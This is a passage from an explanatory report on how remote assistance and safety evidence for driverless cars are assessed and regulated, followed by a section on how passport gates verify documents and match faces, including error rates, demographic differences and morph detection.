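The claim is more believable for advice about where to drive than for advice about what something is. If an assistant suggests a path through a space where a cyclist is riding, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the suggestion. Waymo has published a video of a car delaying a suggested manoeuvre for this reason. But when a car requests help identifying something, it does so because its software cannot identify it reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

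A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at 70 percent, and assistants give the wrong answer once in 50 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5 percent

The assistant's "No" has changed the estimate from "probably on" to "almost certainly off". Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs assistants' answers, but any system that gives them much weight will sometimes follow a wrong one. Designers could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If the two assistants made mistakes independently, a second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.1 percent. But both might misread the same blurred picture, and the extra question would add to the queue.

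In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including its training, against an industry guide. Waymo says it tests whether the car can refuse unsafe paths with every software release. Neither Waymo nor the other companies told Markey how often cars reject advice, or how often they accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

### What the rules require of remote staff

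The United States has no federal standard for remote assistants' qualifications, response times or workload. Zoox is a partial exception, because NHTSA attached training and reporting requirements when it exempted the company's vehicles from some of its rules. Markey wrote in February that only Florida required remote operators to work in the United States, and that Florida also required them to hold a driving licence. He found no federal or state law that explicitly required them to be sober on duty.

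Companies therefore mostly set their own rules. Waymo gives 45 percent of its assistants a random drug and alcohol test every three months. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

Senator Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, made a similar request about Waymo's staff in the Philippines (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

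California regulates remote assistance more closely than most states. It sets training requirements for remote assistants, and Nuro told Markey that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews Nuro's California staff and adds them to the company's permits. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials from July 2026, with a remote operator available at all times. If the line works as intended, a fire crew facing a stalled robotaxi should no longer have to wait 53 minutes for someone to answer.

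## How can anyone show that a driverless car is safe enough?

People in the United States drive about 90 million miles for every death on the roads. A driverless fleet could therefore go a long time without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers. Researchers have tried to address this problem by counting less serious crashes, testing cars in simulation and examining the developer's whole argument that its cars are safe.

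### How many miles would be enough?

By the formula for failure-free software tests, a fleet has to drive about 3 divided by the human death rate, without a death, to show with 95 percent confidence that its own rate is lower. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives:

3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

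By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, almost exactly the distance required if there are no deaths. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Although Waymo did not cause the crash, the death counts in a comparison that ignores fault. Even one death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles.

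Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If people have a death rate r and the cars have a lower rate r′, the distance needed is roughly:

n = r′ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r − r′))²

The first number sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the second gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate it. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, a smaller gap takes far more miles to prove, and an improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion.

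A large improvement is easier to show. An exact version of the calculation shows that a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 570 million miles, roughly twice as far as Waymo has driven.

Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving can't prove driverless cars are safe enough before they go on sale. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving at 25 mph for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already in service, so their miles can't provide proof before sale.

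Software updates make the problem worse because, as with flight software, the count of miles strictly has to restart with each new version. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If, for illustration, it changed its software substantially every two months, each version would cover about 33 million miles, in which human drivers would cause 0.4 deaths at the national rate. Waymo combines the data from all its versions and argues that splitting it would leave too little to analyse. This is reasonable for measuring its average record, but a new version can be worse than the average. After the August 2025 release, for example, its cars began passing stopped school buses.

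### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury crash rates takes far fewer miles of driving. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to a company statement in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human Progress listed reductions of 96 percent at intersections, 92 percent for pedestrians and 82 percent for cyclists.

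Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. These are its counts of crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 94–98% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 63–92% |
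| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 90–100% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 36–58% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes alone and treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the "expected" column. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and counting only passenger vehicles. They count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it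 is.

Next, they adjust for location. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 70 percent of its miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 per million miles

Finally, they correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divide the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 percent to about 74 percent. They make no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, where the reduction is also 82 percent.

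### Checks by outsiders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The study covers about 50 million miles that driverless Waymo cars drove from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers removed minor crashes from the robotaxi figures instead of adding unreported crashes to the human figures. In those years, companies had to report even slight contact to NHTSA, which raised the threshold in June 2025. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They counted doubtful cases as reportable and kept only 22 percent of the incidents.

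Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Their rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. They hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

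Some results were less favourable. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, although that figure is based on two crashes. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark used for human drivers. Waymo's page gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives 1.27. The IIHS figure covers a wider urban area, is not weighted towards busy streets and includes only crashes that people reported. Waymo's own count is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its own benchmark but would still be 47 percent below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes injuries too slight for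 most people to report.

Liability insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on police reports and they reflect fault better than crash counts do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Much of Waymo's advantage therefore can't come from having newer cars.

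### How far can the results be trusted?

Waymo's employees wrote or helped to write much of this research. The company replies that the methods have passed peer review, that it must report crashes to NHTSA by law and that anyone can download the data. The IIHS result makes deliberate bias less plausible. But IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and an error in them would affect every study.

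Another objection is that average human driving is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low. Waymo answers that comparison with the average shows what its cars change on real roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. As a rough test, if half of the human injury crashes were removed from the benchmark but none of the miles, Waymo's reduction would still be 64 percent. The objection is stronger against the claim that Waymo drives better than a good driver than against the claim that it reduces injuries.

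Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags inflate have fallen just as much as injury crashes.

There is still not enough evidence to judge whether driverless cars reduce deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1 on average, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately. It combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injuries, and reports about 3 in total where human drivers would have had 58. That is encouraging, but cars could prevent most serious injuries and still have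 a rare fault that kills people.

The results may also not apply elsewhere, because the cities in the data have little snow and Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance, for example, someone may die even though there was no crash. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026).

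### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No other company has published comparable evidence. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven, and Teoh and colleagues noted that Waymo's competitors release little or no mileage data. US law doesn't require them to release it.

Zoox had 53 incidents in the data that IIHS examined, ten of which a person might have reported to the police. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether ten is good or bad. Tesla publishes crash figures for its supervised system, but they measure the software and an attentive driver together, so they can't show how the car would perform without a driver. Chinese operators publish ride counts, but there appears to be no public crash database like NHTSA's to compare them with.

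Researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, but acknowledges that the method does not measure crash rates. A kind of crash can make up a larger share of the total even when it happens less often. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers were. These crashes still made up about 20 percent of Waymo's total, compared with about 11 percent for human drivers, because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash were even further below those of human drivers.

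### Scenario tests and simulation

Developers can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before they release a car, so they test it in situations that matter for safety. Suppose a car going 20 km/h slower cuts in front of the driverless one. An alert person might take one second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared. The gap closes by 5.6 metres during the reaction and 2.2 metres during the braking, so the person avoids a crash if the other car cuts in at least 8 metres ahead. The test can then require the software to avoid every crash that this person would avoid.

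Engineers repeat such tests with different speeds, gaps, road surfaces and lighting. Ten features with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations, far too many for a test track, so most of this work takes place in simulation. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company's own simulator and covers only crashes that people got into, while a computer may crash in ways that people don't.

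A simulator can also estimate a crash rate:

crash rate = sum over all situations of (times it occurs per mile × chance of a crash each time)

If another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 50,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins, they add one crash per 50 million miles. The estimated crash rate will be too low if engineers underestimate how often cut-ins happen or leave out another dangerous situation.

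*TeraSim* (2025) generates varied traffic instead of relying on a fixed list of situations. Its developers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs and estimated one crash every 240 miles, which they called about 2,000 times the human rate. For the human rate, they seem to have counted crashes rather than the vehicles involved in them. Counting vehicles would bring the figure nearer to 1,300, but the program did very badly by either measure. The test gave the program perfect information about its surroundings, so it left out possible sensor errors.

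Finding serious faults in a weak program is easier than proving that a good one is safe. A simulator with slightly unrealistic pedestrians will still reveal that a car crashes every 240 miles, but if the car crashes only once in a million miles, the same inaccuracy could affect the result more than anything in the car's software. Engineers therefore also have to validate the simulator. They run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then compare braking distances and sensor readings. They also check whether simulated drivers leave the same gaps and make the same mistakes as real ones. The rarest crashes are the hardest to check because there are few real examples to compare with.

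### Making the whole case

A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case. The best-known standard for driverless cars is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It gives developers long lists of hazards and questions to address, and requires an independent assessor to examine the result. It sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require any particular test.

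A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe in Phoenix. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, and supports each one with evidence, which might include track tests, simulations and an analysis of what happens if a camera fails. The developer also has to state its assumptions and choose measurements that would show if one is wrong after the car enters service. For example, the first school bus violation in Austin should have led the developer to re-examine any claim that the car always stops for school buses.

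Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. This is sensible, because a new release has no crash statistics when the company has to decide.

The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An independent assessor reduces this risk only if they have enough time and access to examine the case and the freedom to reject it.

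### Who examines the evidence before use?

Governments differ most in whether an official looks at the evidence before passengers get in:

| Place or rule | What the developer must show | Who examines it before use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The vehicle meets general safety standards | Nobody, unless it needs an exemption |
| California | It meets the conditions of state permits | Two state agencies |
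| United Kingdom | It drives as safely as a careful and competent person | The national government |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | It poses no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority |
| China | It meets national and local permit conditions | Ministries, city officials and test bodies |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A company whose car has ordinary controls needs no federal approval to remove the driver, though NHTSA can investigate and order a recall later. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel. According to Fischer, NHTSA has allowed the company to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

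NHTSA is also developing the first national performance standard for automated driving, through a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International. The transport department has asked Congress to require safety management systems and to approve a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A company could then face less checking in advance than California now requires, depending on what the federal standard contains.

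California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each company's documents but doesn't run a driving test of its own. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which reviews the company's plan for passenger safety.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of "careful and competent" driving, which is more demanding than average human driving because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. That standard is hard to measure because no crash database separates careful drivers from the rest. Officials will probably have to rely on scenario tests and safety cases as well as crash rates. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small passenger pilots before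 then.

The UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one participating country. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and examines the safety case and test results. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval. The regulation will probably enter into force in early 2027, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in the summer that it would enter into force in about a month, which is probably wrong.

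The forum adopted a companion text for countries outside that system, including the United States and China. Both countries helped lead the work, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The text sets similar technical requirements but lets each country decide how to enforce them, so the United States could adopt it and keep self-certification.

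In China, national ministries approve car models for limited trials, as they did with the first two level 3 cars. Robotaxi companies also need permits from each city. They usually start with a safety driver aboard, pass tests at an approved site and build up mileage before the city lets them remove the driver and charge fares. Chinese officials therefore see more evidence in advance than US federal regulators do, but publish little of it, so outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are.

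## How does a passport gate decide that a face matches?

A passport gate must check that the passport is genuine, that it belongs to the person holding it, and that nothing bars that person from crossing the border. Face recognition is used only for the second check. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends steps for European gates in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control Systems* (2015).

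### Checking the passport

The traveller lays the photo page on a reader, which photographs it in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. Software looks for signs of forgery, such as traces of glue, and reads the characters printed along the bottom. The reader needs those characters to unlock the passport's chip, so a stranger can't easily read the chip through a closed cover.

The chip holds files containing the traveller's details and photograph, along with a digital signature. The issuing country calculates a hash of each file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single letter or pixel, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The gate recalculates the hashes from the files, compares them with the signed list and checks the signature with a matching public key. A forger who swaps the photograph can't make a valid new signature without the country's secret key,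 which the forger doesn't have.

A forger could still sign the files with some other key, so the gate also has to confirm that the signing key belongs to the issuing country. Each country uses a master key to certify the keys it signs passports with, and the gate needs a trustworthy list of these master keys. Frontex warns that all the other security checks are worthless without this list. The gate should also check whether the country has withdrawn the signing key. This information is hard to get for many countries, and Frontex advises against failing a passport merely because the check was impossible.

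An exact copy of a chip would carry a valid signature too. Many chips therefore contain another secret that never leaves them, and the gate sends a challenge that only a chip with that secret can answer.

Meanwhile, other computers search databases of stolen documents and wanted people, typically using the printed details rather than the face. A traveller whose face matches may still have to see an officer because of a watchlist entry.

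### Turning two faces into one number

The traveller then looks at a camera. Frontex recommends that it cover people between 140 and 200 cm tall and produce pictures with at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Software finds the face, crops the picture and rotates it until the eyes are level. If the face doesn't match, the gate tries again with new pictures until time runs out.

A neural network converts the live photograph and the one from the chip into two lists of numbers, often 512 in each. The individual numbers don't stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) explains that developers train such a network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting it to raise the similarity score when both show the same person and lower it when they don't.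 After enough pairs, the lists depend mostly on what distinguishes one face from another, and much less on lighting or angle. The network can therefore compare photographs of people who were not in its training data.

A common way to compare lists a and b is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose each list had only three numbers. The passport photograph gives (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) and the live one gives (0.50, 0.80, 0.33). Both lists have a length of about 1, so the score is:

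0.60 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.33 = 0.94

A stranger's face might give (0.80, −0.10, 0.59), which scores 0.40 against the same passport. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would open for the holder but not for the stranger.

### Moving the threshold

The matcher can make two kinds of mistake. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own photograph that it rejects.

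Both occur because scores vary. A new beard or a bad angle lowers a genuine traveller's score, and some strangers look alike. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine scores follow a bell curve around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and strangers' scores follow one around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Three thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Genuine travellers rejected per 10,000 | Strangers accepted per 10,000 |
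|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 62 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 228 | 1 |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine travellers. Reducing one error without increasing the other requires a better network or better photographs, which move the scores of strangers and genuine travellers further apart.

The system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy", according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two governments could buy the same software, set different thresholds and let through very different numbers of impostors.

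### What European rules require

Frontex recommends that gates have a false match rate of at most 0.1 percent and a false non-match rate of at most 5 percent. Stricter legal limits apply to the EU's newer border database, the Entry/Exit System (EES). *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate below 1 percent for faces and below 0.5 percent for fingerprints, both at a false match rate of 0.05 percent. The middle threshold in the made-up example would meet both sets of limits for faces.

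Border authorities should not rely on the supplier's figures alone, and Frontex describes a way to measure false matches while a gate is in use. The gate temporarily keeps the chip photographs of the last ten travellers and compares each new face with all of them. Since these should all be different people, any match is a mistake. Frontex recommends at least 30,000 comparisons, which would take about 3,000 travellers. If the false match rate were 0.1 percent, these would produce about 30 false matches, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

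This method probably makes a gate look more secure than it is. The last ten travellers are men and women of different ages, whereas an impostor would try to use a lookalike's passport.

False non-matches are harder to count because a rejected traveller might be an impostor. The European Commission acknowledges this in its formula, which divides the errors by the number of comparisons "assumed" to be genuine.

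### How well the best software does

NIST tests face recognition software on large collections of official photographs that developers can't see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results as they stood on 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells such software and took part in the tests, but the best and median figures it gives cover all the developers with a result in each test:

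| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

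Photograph quality affects accuracy at least as much as the choice of software. Even the program that did best with kiosk photographs made far more mistakes on them than the median program made with mugshots. Ageing had little effect on the accuracy of the best programs, which is encouraging for passport gates because a passport photograph may be ten years old.

None of these tests reproduces a gate exactly. A passport photograph is much like a visa photograph, since both must show the whole face from the front. It is less certain how closely the live pictures in the tests match those taken at a gate. Officers took the border photographs with webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong light, and the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart, less than half of what Frontex recommends. The kiosks took their pictures without supervision, and many of the faces are tilted downwards. Some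 are partly cut off or have other people behind them.

Like a kiosk, a gate has no operator behind the camera, but it should have better lighting and can discard a poor picture, so its false non-match rate is probably between the visa and kiosk results. NIST's visa test allows one false match in a million, which is 500 times stricter than the EU's limit. The same program would therefore reject fewer genuine travellers at a European border than in the visa test.

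NIST's figures also describe single comparisons, whereas a gate may try several pictures of the same person. Extra tries help genuine travellers who blinked or looked away, but they also give an impostor more chances to match.

### Why almost everyone the gate rejects is genuine

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 travellers a day use the gates at an airport, the false non-match rate is 2 percent, and one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor. Nobody knows the real number of impostors, because the successful ones don't get counted.

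The gates would wrongly reject about this many people a day:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

An impostor would turn up about once every ten days. In that time the gates would reject about 2,000 genuine travellers, so even if they also stopped the impostor, only about one rejection in 2,000 would be correct. The officer who deals with rejected travellers also makes mistakes, and almost everyone the officer sees would be a genuine traveller with a bad photograph.

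Better software would reduce the workload. With a false non-match rate of 0.5 percent, the gates would reject 50 genuine travellers a day. Impostors are so rare that they would still make up only about one in 500 of the people rejected.

The gates would miss few impostors if each one carried a randomly chosen passport. At a false match rate of 0.05 percent, one impostor in 2,000 would get through, or one every 55 years at this airport. But if every impostor resembled the passport's owner closely enough to have a 1 in 50 chance, one would get through about every 16 months.

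### Searching a gallery

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison to check that the traveller is who they claim to be. Face recognition can also search a gallery of many people, for instance to look for wanted people in a crowd. NIST calls it a false alarm when a search matches someone to a different person's entry in the gallery, and a miss when it fails to find their own.

If each comparison has a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is roughly:

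1 − (1 − f)^N

At the highest false-match rate the EU allows for one-to-one checks, a search of 10,000 photographs would produce five false matches on average, and almost always at least one. A threshold that works well at a gate is therefore too lenient for searching a large gallery. These figures are only a guide, because they treat a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons, and some search programs don't work that way.

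The EES needs both kinds of check, and the European Commission set separate limits for searches. No more than one search in 1,000 may wrongly return another person, and the system must miss fewer than 1 percent of registered people when it uses face and fingerprints together. If the gallery held 50 million people, the formula would give a limit of about one false match in 50 billion comparisons, which is one reason to add fingerprints.

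The United States uses a smaller search at many airports. A camera photographs each passenger, and US Customs and Border Protection compares the picture with a gallery of people it expects on that flight. With 300 passengers in the gallery and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false match is about 0.3 percent. The agency supported a NIST test of such searches.

Police searches are much riskier than passport gates, because the pictures may come from surveillance cameras and the people in them are not cooperating. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Those errors are weak evidence about how accurate a well-lit passport gate is.

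### Who gets more errors?

The error rates differ by age, sex and origin. NIST's tables group results by region of birth, a rough substitute for race, rather than by skin tone. To make the substitute more reliable, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

False match rates vary most across demographic groups. NIST measures them by comparing good photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and region, according to its *FRTE Demographics*, because such a pair is a better model of an impostor than two random strangers would be. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results from March 2025, when NIST last updated this table, and found that the most accurate program falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women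 over 65.

For the ten most accurate programs, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. People from South and East Asia also had higher rates than Eastern Europeans. The average rate was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35.

The largest ratios may be unreliable because small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds more noise. If a country's records contain more photographs under the wrong name, more correct matches will also be counted as false. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is only about 1.5 times, but he has an interest in a low figure and the report gives no data to support his. NIST's figures are better evidence, though the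 exact ratios are uncertain.

A false match at a gate makes a lost or stolen passport more useful to someone of the same sex, age and origin as its owner, but it does not delay the owner. One false match in 50 is 40 times the EU's overall limit, so a gate could meet the limit on average and still protect some people's passports poorly. In a watchlist search, the same weakness harms innocent travellers, because officers may stop them for resembling someone else.

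False non-match rates vary much less between groups than false match rates do. NIST's 2019 study found that false non-match rates often differed by less than a factor of three. But these errors directly affect genuine travellers. If a gate wrongly rejects 2 percent of one group and 4 percent of another, members of the second group have to see an officer twice as often.

The two problems also have different remedies. NIST attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Airports can fix much of this with better lamps and cameras. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because the network gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. Too few photographs of a group in the training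 data can cause this, in which case the developer has to retrain the network.

### Disguises and blended photographs

An impostor may try to deceive the camera with a disguise or a picture of someone else. Frontex recommends a liveness check, which uses sensors or software to detect signs that the camera is not viewing a real, undisguised face. It also suggests that staff watch by video. In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs designed to detect such deception in ordinary images. Some detected two or three kinds, but none detected them all.

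Morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces and resemble both, are harder to deal with at the gate. If a passport office accepts one, both people may be able to use the passport. The chip's signature doesn't reveal the morph, because it proves only that the issuing country stored the photograph.

Software can look for a morph by examining the suspect photograph alone or by comparing it with another photograph taken under trusted conditions. NIST's guidance of August 2025 gives detection rates for both methods when the software wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine photographs. Software that examined a single photograph detected up to 100 percent of morphs when it had been trained on examples from the tool that made them, but well under 40 percent when it had not. Comparing two photographs was more consistent, with detection rates of 72 to 90 percent.

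Even these rates would create a lot of work. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, ten of them with morphs. The better method would find seven to nine of the ten but also flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, and staff would have to examine them all.

Keeping morphs out of passports is more effective than detecting them at the border. If an official takes the photograph, the applicant cannot supply an altered one. Since May 2025, Germany has accepted only digital passport photographs taken at the passport office or sent securely by an approved photographer. Passports issued under older rules will stay valid for years, so border checks still matter. Frontex has joined iMARS, a European research project on detecting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Frontex updates document fraud detection system with new technical standards*.

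Responsibility for the problem is divided. A technical specification from the European standards body CEN (2025) covers biometric checks at borders but excludes the taking of photographs for passport applications, which is the stage where a morph gets into a passport.

### Where travellers meet these systems in 2026

Britain has more than 270 gates at 15 airports and rail terminals, according to its government. They are open to British citizens and to visitors from the EU and several other countries, including the United States and Japan. Australia introduced its SmartGates in 2007 and now uses them for departures as well as arrivals.

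In the United States, a rule that took effect in December 2025 lets border officials photograph nearly all non-citizens when they enter and leave. Citizens may decline to be photographed. The government deletes citizens' photographs after 12 hours but keeps those of non-citizens for 75 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The EU's Entry/Exit System began operating in October 2025 and has been fully operational since 10 April 2026. It operates at the external borders of 29 countries and covers non-EU nationals who visit for up to 90 days in any 180. According to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*, officers scan a traveller's fingerprints and photograph their face on the first visit, and normally only have to check the traveller against that record on later visits. People with biometric passports can use self-service equipment at crossings that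 have it.

An ordinary gate needs only the passport and the person in front of it. The EES also keeps a central record, so it can reveal that one person is using two passports in different names. *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026) describes a case in Romania, where the authorities found a traveller with two identities whom border officers had already refused entry several times. A one-to-one check might have passed both passports, since each could have carried a photo of the traveller's real face.

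The European Commission counted 66 million entries since the EES launched in its 2026 State of Schengen report, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* (2026). Daily fingerprint checks against EU databases had risen from about 17,000 to 87,000. Queues of two to three hours formed at some airports over Easter, and the EU has let countries suspend parts of the system at busy times.

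Border authorities had refused entry to 32,000 people, or about one for every 2,000 entries recorded. Almost 7,000 of those people had overstayed on an earlier visit and nearly 800 were considered security threats, so the number of refusals doesn't show how well the face matching works. The European Commission requires eu-LISA, the agency that runs the central system, to measure matching errors at least once a month. But eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) promises regular statistics on entries, exits, overstays and use of the system without mentioning error rates.

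## What does the officer behind the passport gates do, and does it help?
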